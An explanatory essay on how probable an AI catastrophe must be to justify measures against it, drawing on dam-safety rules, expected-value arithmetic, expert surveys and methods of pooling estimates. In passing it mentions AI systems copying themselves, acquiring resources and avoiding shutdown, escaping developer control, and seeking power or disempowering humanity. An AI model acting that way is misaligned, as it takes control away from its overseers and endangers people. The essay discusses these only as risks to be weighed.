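# How Probable Must an AI Catastrophe Be to Justify Major Effort Against It?

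## What a probability threshold decides

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of comparable scale, caused by artificial intelligence. Researchers, executives and forecasters have estimated its probability, often called p(doom), at anywhere from far below 1% to above 50%. A probability threshold is the lowest probability at which a given response, such as a research programme, a licensing law or a halt to development, makes sense. People who call an estimate high or low often don't say which response they have in mind.

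This makes the public argument hard to follow. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cited this alongside the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, and remarked that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Soares goes further in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. He thinks that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Yet people with far lower estimates can want much the same policies as he does. In a comment printed with Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, someone, apparently a reader, argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction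 call for very similar responses, since in either case the aim would be to cut the chance by a few orders of magnitude, though to other people 1% sounds like something that will not happen.

The best-known joint declaration on the subject, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, calls for making the mitigation of that risk "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no probability. Its signatories had to agree only that the probability is high enough to justify that priority. Narayanan and Kapoor, two prominent critics, grant in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that a 10% chance over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society. But they argue that policymakers should not act on the estimates, because no validated model or method supports them.

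Two people can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and disagree about what to do, or the reverse. This is partly because "high enough" can refer to three different thresholds.

### Three bars and one dam

Safety regulators have long kept these thresholds separate. In 2001, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which classifies every risk as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable.

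The top of the tolerable region is the tolerability limit, the level of risk above which nobody may impose an activity on other people, whatever its benefits. HSE sets this limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public. The limit is based on the idea that every individual has an unconditional right to some level of protection, which even large benefits to everyone else cannot override.

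A de minimis level is the risk below which a regulator takes no action. The nearest equivalent at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is a 1 in a million chance of death per year. HSE calls this extremely small compared with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime, but it still expects firms to take reasonably practicable precautions against risks that small.

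The action threshold is the lowest probability at which a given measure is worth its cost. Unlike the other two thresholds, it is specific to a measure, so a single hazard has a separate action threshold for each measure one could take against it. English law has a version of the idea. Edwards v. The National Coal Board concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. In the passage that HSE quotes, the Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures necessary to eliminate it.

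A dam's risk can be low enough to tolerate but too high to ignore. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates hydropower dams, and its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) use the same limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for the person most at risk. Suppose a breach of a hypothetical dam would kill 40 people in the village below, including one resident who never leaves the house. Engineers put the chance of a breach at 1 in 50,000 per year. That resident's yearly risk is therefore 1 in 50,000, five times below the limit, and the owner may keep the dam in service. The risk is still twenty times HSE's threshold of 1 in a million, so it is too large to ignore. Whether anyone should spend money on reducing it depends on what the money would achieve, which requires an expected-value calculation.

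Expected value is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. The federal agency that owns many of the large dams in the American West measures danger to life in this way: the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) multiply the yearly probability of each way a dam could fail by the deaths it would cause, and add up the products. For the imagined dam the sum is short:

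1/50,000 × 40 deaths = 0.0008 expected deaths per year, or 0.04 over fifty years.

The figure of 0.04 deaths means that a thousand such dams, each run for fifty years, would on average produce one breach and 40 deaths.

To compare prevented deaths with costs, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, the total a population will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. FERC cites a US Department of Transportation figure of $9.2 million. Suppose a siren would halve the deaths from a breach. Over fifty years it would prevent 0.02 expected deaths, worth $184,000, so the owner should buy it if it costs $100,000. A new spillway that removed nine-tenths of the breach probability would prevent 0.036 expected deaths over the same period, worth about $331,000. If it cost $50 million, it would cost about 150 times its benefit. These figures leave out property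 damage and do not discount later years. Regulators often tilt such comparisons towards safety, and FERC describes Australian guidance that treats spending up to about ten times the benefit as reasonable for risks just under the limit, but the spillway would far exceed that ratio.

If the engineers revise the chance of a breach to 1 in 5,000 per year, the spillway's benefit rises tenfold, to about $3.3 million, which is still less than its cost. But the resident's risk is now double the limit, and FERC's guidelines call for bringing it below the limit "regardless of cost considerations", except in extraordinary circumstances. If the spillway is the only way to do that, the owner has to build it or stop operating. FERC traces this conflict to two principles behind its rules, equity, which caps the risk each person may be exposed to, and efficiency, which directs money to where it does the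 most good.

If the chance is instead revised down to 1 in 5 million, the risk falls below HSE's lower boundary and the siren's benefit shrinks to under $2,000, which is less than the siren costs. A $500 repair with the same effect would still be worth making. To illustrate why cost matters, FERC says that most people would spend one dollar to make a death a thousand times less likely but would refuse to spend a billion to cut its probability by 0.0000001 percent. Perhaps for this reason, FERC defines no broadly acceptable level of risk for dams. The Bureau of Reclamation does draw a line at 1 in a million, but as a point of diminishing returns, since a dam below it would compete for funds with others that are far more likely to fail. For example, it would exclude rebuilding an entire spillway to reduce a yearly failure probability from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million, as grossly disproportionate.

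It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Axios's comparison of AI with planes and reactors is about whether the risk is tolerable. If the comparison is sound, it counts against developers imposing the risk at all, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on a particular safety programme. A calculation that a research programme is worth many times its cost doesn't show that the risk is intolerable, because the same result could hold for a tolerable risk. Showing that 1% is far above any de minimis level establishes only that someone ought to look for measures worth taking.

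The regulators' figures may not apply to AI. HSE warns that its criteria for accidents with many deaths apply directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam. The Bureau of Reclamation says it takes no broader view of what level of risk society should accept. Anyone who uses these limits for AI therefore needs to argue that they apply. HSE also thinks that society finds some risks unacceptable, however unlikely, because the consequences are too extreme, and a limit on the risk to one person cannot reflect that concern.

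In AI policy, "threshold" usually means a capability threshold, which is a level of performance, such as skill at cyberattacks, that triggers set precautions when a model reaches it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds and defined "too dangerous to release" by capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes capability thresholds as the most common way of setting risk acceptance criteria. But calling a capability too dangerous requires some view of how much risk is too much, so the 2024 paper's summary recommends that companies state the risk they would accept and use it to help set capability thresholds. It would base actual decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. It regards regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define the acceptable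 level of risk. FERC similarly holds that society, not a dam's owner, determines what risk is tolerable.

### What a verdict needs

To judge whether a probability of catastrophe justifies a particular measure, we also need the size of the loss, the cost and effectiveness of the measure, and a decision rule. In most public exchanges, people give only the probability, and often an incomplete one.

A usable probability comes with a period and a definition of the catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes this requirement from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and found that experts' predictions were often too vague to hold them to account. Hubinger's figure meets the requirement because it refers to human extinction within ten years. So do forecasts made by AI systems in a project Tetlock is part of, which put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at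 under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which specifies neither the event nor the date. Ranking these numbers would mean very little, because Hubinger's figure and the project's forecasts cover different events and periods, and Amodei's figure doesn't define either.

A forecast also depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do. Soares's claim is conditional on someone building smarter-than-human AI with roughly current methods, so he could hold it and still think extinction unlikely if he expected governments to prevent anyone from building it. According to another remark printed with Hanania's essay, some optimistic forecasters are surely counting on governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, their low numbers are no argument against regulation, just as a low rate of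 house fires is no argument against fire codes. The calculation should use the probability of catastrophe without the measure under discussion.

The loss is at least the lives of everyone alive at the time. Whether it also includes the people who would otherwise have been born later is a moral question, and the answer can change the result by many orders of magnitude. The downsides of a measure include more than the money spent on it. A halt to AI development would also delay whatever good the technology would have done, which may include saving lives.

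A measure's effectiveness is the share of the catastrophe probability that it removes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety. He writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, which is surely worth it. This calculation treats 0.1% as 0.1 percentage points, since eight million is a thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion. The mathematicians would have to remove one-hundredth of the risk if the probability starts at 10%, and one-tenth if it starts at 1%. If it starts below 0.1%, no work could achieve the reduction. A low estimate therefore weakens the case because there is less risk to remove, even though the loss would be just as large.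 The figure of eight million also depends entirely on theoretical work lowering the probability by that much, which Gowers supposes but does not claim.

The decision rule determines how to combine these inputs. Maximising expected value and applying a tolerability limit can lead to opposite decisions from the same inputs, as the dam with a 1 in 5,000 chance of failure shows. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect propose a further condition. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, especially when the policy is costly. On this view, a shaky 5% estimate might justify funding research but not banning anything. Someone who cares only about expected value would reply that inaction also rests on a probability estimate,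 usually an unstated one.

### Why "major effort" needs a price

Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute, readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, at least in the short term, than better theory. Both the treaty and the theory count as efforts against AI catastrophe. A small research grant pays some salaries, while a ten-year halt, or the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would mean forgoing much of what a large industry might produce and policing every country able to build the systems. We can't say whether a 1% probability justifies "major effort" until we know which of these efforts is being proposed.

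Some made-up figures show how widely the required probability can vary between measures. Suppose a grant is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 100,000. Suppose a halt costs a million times as much and removes a thousand times as much of the risk. The halt then costs a thousand times more per unit of risk removed, so by expected value it needs a probability a thousand times higher, which is 1%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% will both support the halt, so their disagreement doesn't affect that choice. Someone who puts it at 0.1% will fund the grant and oppose the halt. If the halt were thirty times less effective, its threshold would rise to 30%, and the person at 2% would oppose it without having changed their estimate, while the person at 50% would still support it.

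Deciding whether a probability of catastrophe justifies major effort takes several steps, most of which use results from earlier ones. The first is to choose a probability from estimates that disagree and convert it from a long-run figure into a yearly risk of death, the form in which regulators write their limits. One can then compare that figure with limits on the risk to one person, limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and the odds that physicists accepted for atmospheric ignition and particle colliders. The next step is to calculate the break-even probability, at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost, with and without future generations, and match it to measures of different sizes. An alternative to that calculation is a rule that caps the chance of disaster instead of weighing it. Any tolerable total must then be divided among developers, training runs and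 years. The results can be checked against how governments and individuals have acted on other small probabilities of disaster. The last step is to ask whether even the lowest estimates still justify action.

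## Choosing a probability when estimates disagree

The most widely quoted estimates of AI catastrophe come from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She describes her methods in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the surveys. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied. Each received one of three questions at random. The general version asked how likely further progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version set a limit of 100 years, and the third covered only catastrophes resulting from human inability to control AI. The median answer to each was 5% or 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also gives the mean for the general version, 16.2%.

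Researchers answered the latest round of the survey in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, about 10% of the people invited replied, yielding 1,580 usable responses.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and experts on AI and other dangers. They argued in teams and revised their forecasts over several months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

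The public learns of individuals' estimates mostly through the press. Axios reported Hubinger's and Amodei's, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives Hinton's latest. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews with current and former laboratory staff, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

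| Date | Who | Event | Period | Median, or single figure | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% | – |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers, AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers, AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% | 18.3% |
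| 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% | – |
| 2025 | Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | – |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | – |
| September 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% | – |
| 2026 | Neel Nanda | Extinction | None | At least 10% | – |
| 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | None | About 50% | – |
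| September 2026 | Marcus Williams | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% | – |

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. The tournament figures cover only extinction, while the surveys also include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of the future. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the survey probability is for literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation, so it isn't a forecast of what will happen. Reporting can also be inconsistent about the period an estimate covers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure as covering the next decade, but the summary above the article gives the period as "this decade", which would end years earlier.

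Other polls use the word catastrophe for events much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but its examples are over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's later polls of experts and forecasters also use a lower bar than extinction. In late spring 2026 the Institute asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Averaging answers to these questions with answers about extinction would not give the probability of any single event.

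### Who answers, and how the question affects them

People who join discussions of AI risk tend to be worried about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at the Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, three times the researchers' mean on a similar question. Self-selection is probably one reason, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between the polls. The interviews with laboratory staff have the same weakness. As SMARTmania notes, the interviewers admit that they approached people through their own contacts and that mainly those with something to say agreed to take part.

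The researcher surveys are less exposed to this problem. Grace's invitations did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so enthusiasts can't have produced that number. But the large majority of those invited never replied, and selection could even work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

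O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities because they think it conceals the diversity and uncertainty among researchers. They instead asked over 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. This is evidence against claims that the field is preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't contradict surveys that ask for probabilities. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. An expected-value calculation should use the 10% estimate.

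The format of the question may matter more. In one experiment in the tournament report, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that the effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Her reply seems right about the median, but it is less reassuring about the low answers, since she herself suspects that many entries of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

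Some people refuse to give a number. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group held that too little is known for any estimate. An average of the numbers leaves that third group out. (The claim that all such estimates are too unreliable to use comes up again with the lowest estimates.)

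### Four ways to combine five estimates

Pooling means combining several people's estimates into one. Suppose five forecasters put the probability of the same catastrophe over the same period at 0.01%, 0.4%, 5%, 20% and 50%, and that a measure is worth its cost if the probability is at least 10%.

The median is the middle value once the estimates stand in order, here 5%. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by their number:

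(0.01 + 0.4 + 5 + 20 + 50) / 5 = 15.1%.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. First, convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives about 0.0001, 0.0040, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Next, multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which gives about 0.022. Finally, convert these pooled odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves:

0.022 / 1.022 = 2.2%.

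The last method is to count how many of the five people's estimates exceed the threshold. Two do, so the measure fails by majority vote. All four methods use the same estimates, but the measure passes only under the arithmetic mean.

The same thing happens with real answers. In the 2023 survey the mean was 16.2%, although at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. In the 2024 round the median had reached 10%, and Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least that much across the three versions of the question. Anyone applying a 10% threshold to the median or to a majority vote would have found it unmet in 2023 and met in 2024. The change in opinion was probably smaller than this suggests. The mean rose only to 18.3%, and people favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. If two in every hundred respondents had answered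 5% instead of 10% in 2024, fewer than half would have given 10% or more.

An average can also hide a majority above the bar. If three people say 12% and two say 0.001%, the mean is 7.2%.

### Which rule suits which purpose

The arithmetic mean follows from treating the estimates as rival hypotheses. Suppose a government gives each of the five forecasters a one-in-five chance of being right about AI. In a population of eight billion, the expected number of deaths is four billion if the person at 50% is right and 800,000 if the person at 0.01% is right. Averaging over all five gives 1.2 billion, or 15.1% of the population. Using the geometric mean of odds would give about 170 million, which is too low by a factor of seven for someone who holds those one-in-five weights.

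When forecasts are weighted equally, a single alarmed forecaster can decide the result. With five forecasters, one who says 50% lifts the mean to at least 10%, even if the other four say zero. But the government doesn't have to weight them equally, and it can bring the mean below 10% by giving the forecaster at 50% a low enough chance of being right. So the argument should be about how much credence that forecaster deserves. Switching to the median ignores how high the top estimates are without giving any reason to think they are wrong.

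Jaime Sevilla, who works on AI forecasting, argued for the geometric mean of odds in *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds* (2021) and later posts. One of its merits is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose all five forecasters agree that some new evidence, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, is ten times more likely if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Each then multiplies their odds by ten. The geometric mean of odds comes to 18% in either order, while the arithmetic mean of probabilities comes to 40% if they update first and 64% if they pool first.

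Someone who treats the estimates as rival hypotheses can reply that the evidence also bears on which forecaster is right, since the person at 50% expected it far more than the person at 0.01% did. If the government shifts its weights accordingly, updating first also gives 64%. The inconsistency comes from keeping the weights equal after the evidence comes in.

Sevilla also points out that the geometric mean of odds scored better than the arithmetic mean on resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. This is good evidence for using the geometric mean on ordinary questions, where forecasters often hold different pieces of information and a pooled forecast should reflect all of them. It is weaker evidence for using it on extinction, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that.

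The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to how small the smallest estimates are. If the lowest of the five forecasters says 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean falls from 2.2% to 0.9%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. An answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and an answer of 100% means infinite odds. The surveys contain both, since Grace mentions the zeros and Hanania notes that the 2024 answers go up to 100%. An analyst would have to replace these answers with invented numbers, and the result would depend on the numbers chosen. The lightning experiment suggests that the question's format affects people's tiny probabilities the most.

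The break-even calculations later in the argument should therefore use the arithmetic mean, with weights that the decision-maker can defend. The median is better for describing what a typical researcher thinks, since a few extreme answers can't move it far. Counting is suited to questions of consent, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) used a version of it. The paper reported that a majority of national security experts saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above their own tolerance for continuing to pursue global AI leadership. This result can help a government gauge how much support it would find, but not how much a given measure would achieve.

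Individual estimates can also be misleading. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. Their expected probability is about 10%, but if asked for a typical value they might say 1%. Answers like this would be too low even before anyone pooled them.

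### When many estimates are really one

None of these rules can detect that people have copied each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10% from 241 language models given the question from the researcher surveys. The models were presumably trained on those surveys and articles about them, so their agreement adds little to the researchers' own answers.

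People also share sources. One commenter on an earlier poll, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, thought that people with high estimates might have been overrepresented, or that respondents who followed the forum's debate might have taken their starting point from it. In the example of the five forecasters, suppose that two more people join and say 50% because they read the same book as the first person who said it. The mean rises from 15.1% to 25.1%, the median rises from 5% to 20%, and four out of seven forecasters are now above the bar. The geometric mean of odds rises to 6.2%. The measure now passes under three rules instead of one, although the group has no new evidence. If all three people rely on one argument, it would be more reasonable to give them the combined weight of one forecaster.

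### Froolow's attempt to dissolve the risk

Froolow (2022), in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argued that the usual estimates are too high because they ignore uncertainty about the probabilities they combine. The essay uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires several conditions, including that people can build powerful AI systems and that some of those systems seek power in unintended ways. Froolow collected estimates for each condition from people concerned with AI risk, then repeatedly drew a value for each at random from the spread of answers and multiplied the values together. Most of the products were small, because one low value makes the whole product low. The headline estimate was about 1.6%, and Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

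Accounting for uncertainty can lower the median estimate without changing the mean. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step is independently as likely to have a 90% chance of happening as a 10% chance. The probability that both happen is then 81% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 1% a quarter of the time. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if we ignored the spread and multiplied the average chances, 50% by 50%.

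Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, raised this as one of their main objections. A low headline figure depends on summarising the results with a geometric mean or a median, but someone deciding how much to spend needs the arithmetic mean. Another objection was that the simulation draws each step separately, although someone who is wrong about one step is likely to be wrong about others in the same direction. If the two steps in the example are always both high or both low, the products are 81% and 1%, and the mean rises to 41%.

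Froolow's result is useful for deciding what to research, though it doesn't justify using 1.6% in an expected-value calculation. If most of the expected loss comes from a minority of dangerous worlds, research that could show which kind of world we are in would be very valuable, because a government could then reserve the most expensive measures for a dangerous one.

### Why more discussion has not closed the gap

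The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether people with low and high estimates could persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Half of the 22 participants were sceptical and half were concerned. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

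The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups' estimates by only about one percentage point. The study found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other's arguments. It traced more of the disagreement to differences in long-run expectations and general outlook, such as how much weight to give the fact that predictions of upheaval usually fail.

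The arithmetic mean of the two groups' medians is 10.1%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The case for the lower figure is strongest when each group knows things the other doesn't, because a good pooling rule would then combine their knowledge. But the two groups had heard each other's arguments and still disagreed, which looks much more like a conflict between rival hypotheses. A government that gives each group an even chance of being right should use about 10% in an expected-value calculation. If it thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right, it should use about 2%.

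The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, and the concerned participants' was 40%. Part of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about how soon a disaster might come.

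## Converting a long-run estimate into a yearly risk of death

An estimate such as "10% by 2100" covers more than seventy years, whereas safety regulators set limits for a single year. If we compare 10% with a limit of one in a million a year, the risk from AI appears to be 100,000 times too high. When both figures are yearly, it is about 1,400 times too high.

Let P be the cumulative probability, the chance that the catastrophe happens at some time within a stated period, and let T be the length of that period in years. The annual hazard, h, is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If h is the same every year, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h)², and the whole period with probability (1 − h)^T. That last figure must equal 1 − P, so:

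h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% chance of catastrophe over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 corresponds to a constant annual hazard, h, of about 0.00142, or 1 in 700, because the 74th root of 0.9 is about 0.99858. Multiplying h by the share of people the catastrophe would kill gives the individual fatality risk, which is one person's chance of dying from a given source in a year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk is also about 1 in 700.

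| Cumulative probability | Yearly risk if spread over 74 years | Yearly risk if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 107 | 1 in 15 |
| 10% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 95 |
| 1% | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 740,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

For small probabilities, dividing P by T is nearly as good. It gives 1 in 740 for the 10% estimate. For the 50% estimate it gives 1 in 148 instead of 1 in 107, because it doesn't account for humanity facing each later year's risk only if it has survived the earlier years.

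Inverting the formula gives P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, which converts a yearly risk into a long-run one. A risk of one in a million a year adds up to 0.0074% by 2100, and a risk of one in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.74%.

An estimate can't be converted into a yearly risk unless it covers a stated period. Irving's 50% would mean a risk of 1 in 15 a year if he meant the next ten years, and 1 in 145 if he meant a century. The general question in the AI Impacts surveys has the same problem, because it sets no deadline.

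### When the risk falls

The formula assumes that the hazard is constant, and this assumption can determine whether an estimate exceeds a yearly limit. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.5%. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 15,000 a year, which is below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the same 0.5% falls entirely within the next ten years, because that is when people will first build systems capable of causing extinction, the yearly risk is 1 in 2,000 for a decade, which is five times the limit, and then zero.

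Few forecasters seem to believe in a constant hazard. The participants in the 2022 tournament gave separate probabilities of extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%, and the AI experts' were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. Subtracting each figure from the next and converting the difference gives a rough yearly hazard for each period. (It is only rough because the difference between two medians need not be the median difference.)

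| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2031–2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2051–2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly over the 78 years would give a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is about 400 times too high for the first period and somewhat too low for the last. The experts' estimate of the yearly risk peaks before 2050 and then declines. The figures for the 2020s are probably the most out of date.

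Precautions may be needed now even if the hazard this decade is low. The annual hazard counts deaths in the year they would occur, but the decisions that lead to them may come much earlier. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a study of historical base rates for AI disasters, Freitas-Groff argues that what ultimately matters is whether AI ever causes a catastrophe that people could have prevented. He adds that nearer risks may still deserve more weight, since there may be more chances to prevent distant ones.

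### Catastrophes that do not kill everyone

If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population, a 10% chance of it by 2100 gives the average person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 7,000, compared with 1 in 700 if it would kill everyone. The risk could differ widely between people, since a war or an engineered pandemic would hit some countries much harder than others.

The share of people killed matters most when "catastrophe" has a low threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a million deaths, about 0.012% of the world's population, were enough to qualify. A 10% chance of exactly a million deaths over five years gives the average person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 400,000. A 10% chance of extinction over the same period gives 1 in 48, which is over 8,000 times as high. If an outcome qualified only because it caused $100 billion in losses, there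 might be no deaths to convert.

The conversion doesn't work for permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. Suppose someone's 10% estimate consists of a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of disempowerment without deaths. The yearly risk of death is then about 1 in 3,500, which leaves out the 8%. This person may consider the two outcomes equally bad, but a limit on deaths applies only to extinction.

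The part that a yearly risk of death leaves out could be large. Freitas-Groff looked at reference classes, groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, such as the effect of humans on other species. Depending on how he combined them, the average probability of human extinction by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%, and the average share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control was between 16% and 26%. He stresses that the exercise is rough, and some of that control might benefit people. He expects the full risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two ranges. If he is right, a yearly risk of death is a lower bound on what an AI catastrophe threatens.

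Counting disempowerment as equivalent to some number of deaths would give a single total, but that total would no longer be a risk of death. Using it with a limit based on people's chances of dying would require a separate argument.

### Risks that people take all at once

Freitas-Groff also notes that some risks have a natural yearly rate, while others are tied to a single event. An asteroid can strike in any year, so it makes sense to ask how likely one is to cause extinction in a given year. One can also ask how likely an asteroid is to cause extinction if it strikes, which doesn't depend on the year.

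Switching on a new kind of AI system might be an event of the second type. Imagine a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone within days of being switched on, and no chance afterwards. The risk is 1 in 20 in the year someone switches it on and zero in every other year. Its developer could spread the 5% over 74 years and report a risk of 1 in 1,400 a year, or over 148 years and report about half that. Either period would be arbitrary, because the danger lasts only days.

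Averaging the risk over many years also obscures who bears it. An 80-year-old would face the full 5% but would not live through most of the years used in the average. A limit meant to protect individuals should therefore apply to the risk in the year they are exposed.

If nobody knows when the system will be ready, the public can estimate its risk of death in a given year by multiplying the chance that the developer switches the system on that year by the chance that it kills people if switched on. If those chances are 10% and 5%, the risk is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. But whoever decides whether to switch it on should use 5%, since the decision removes the uncertainty about the date.

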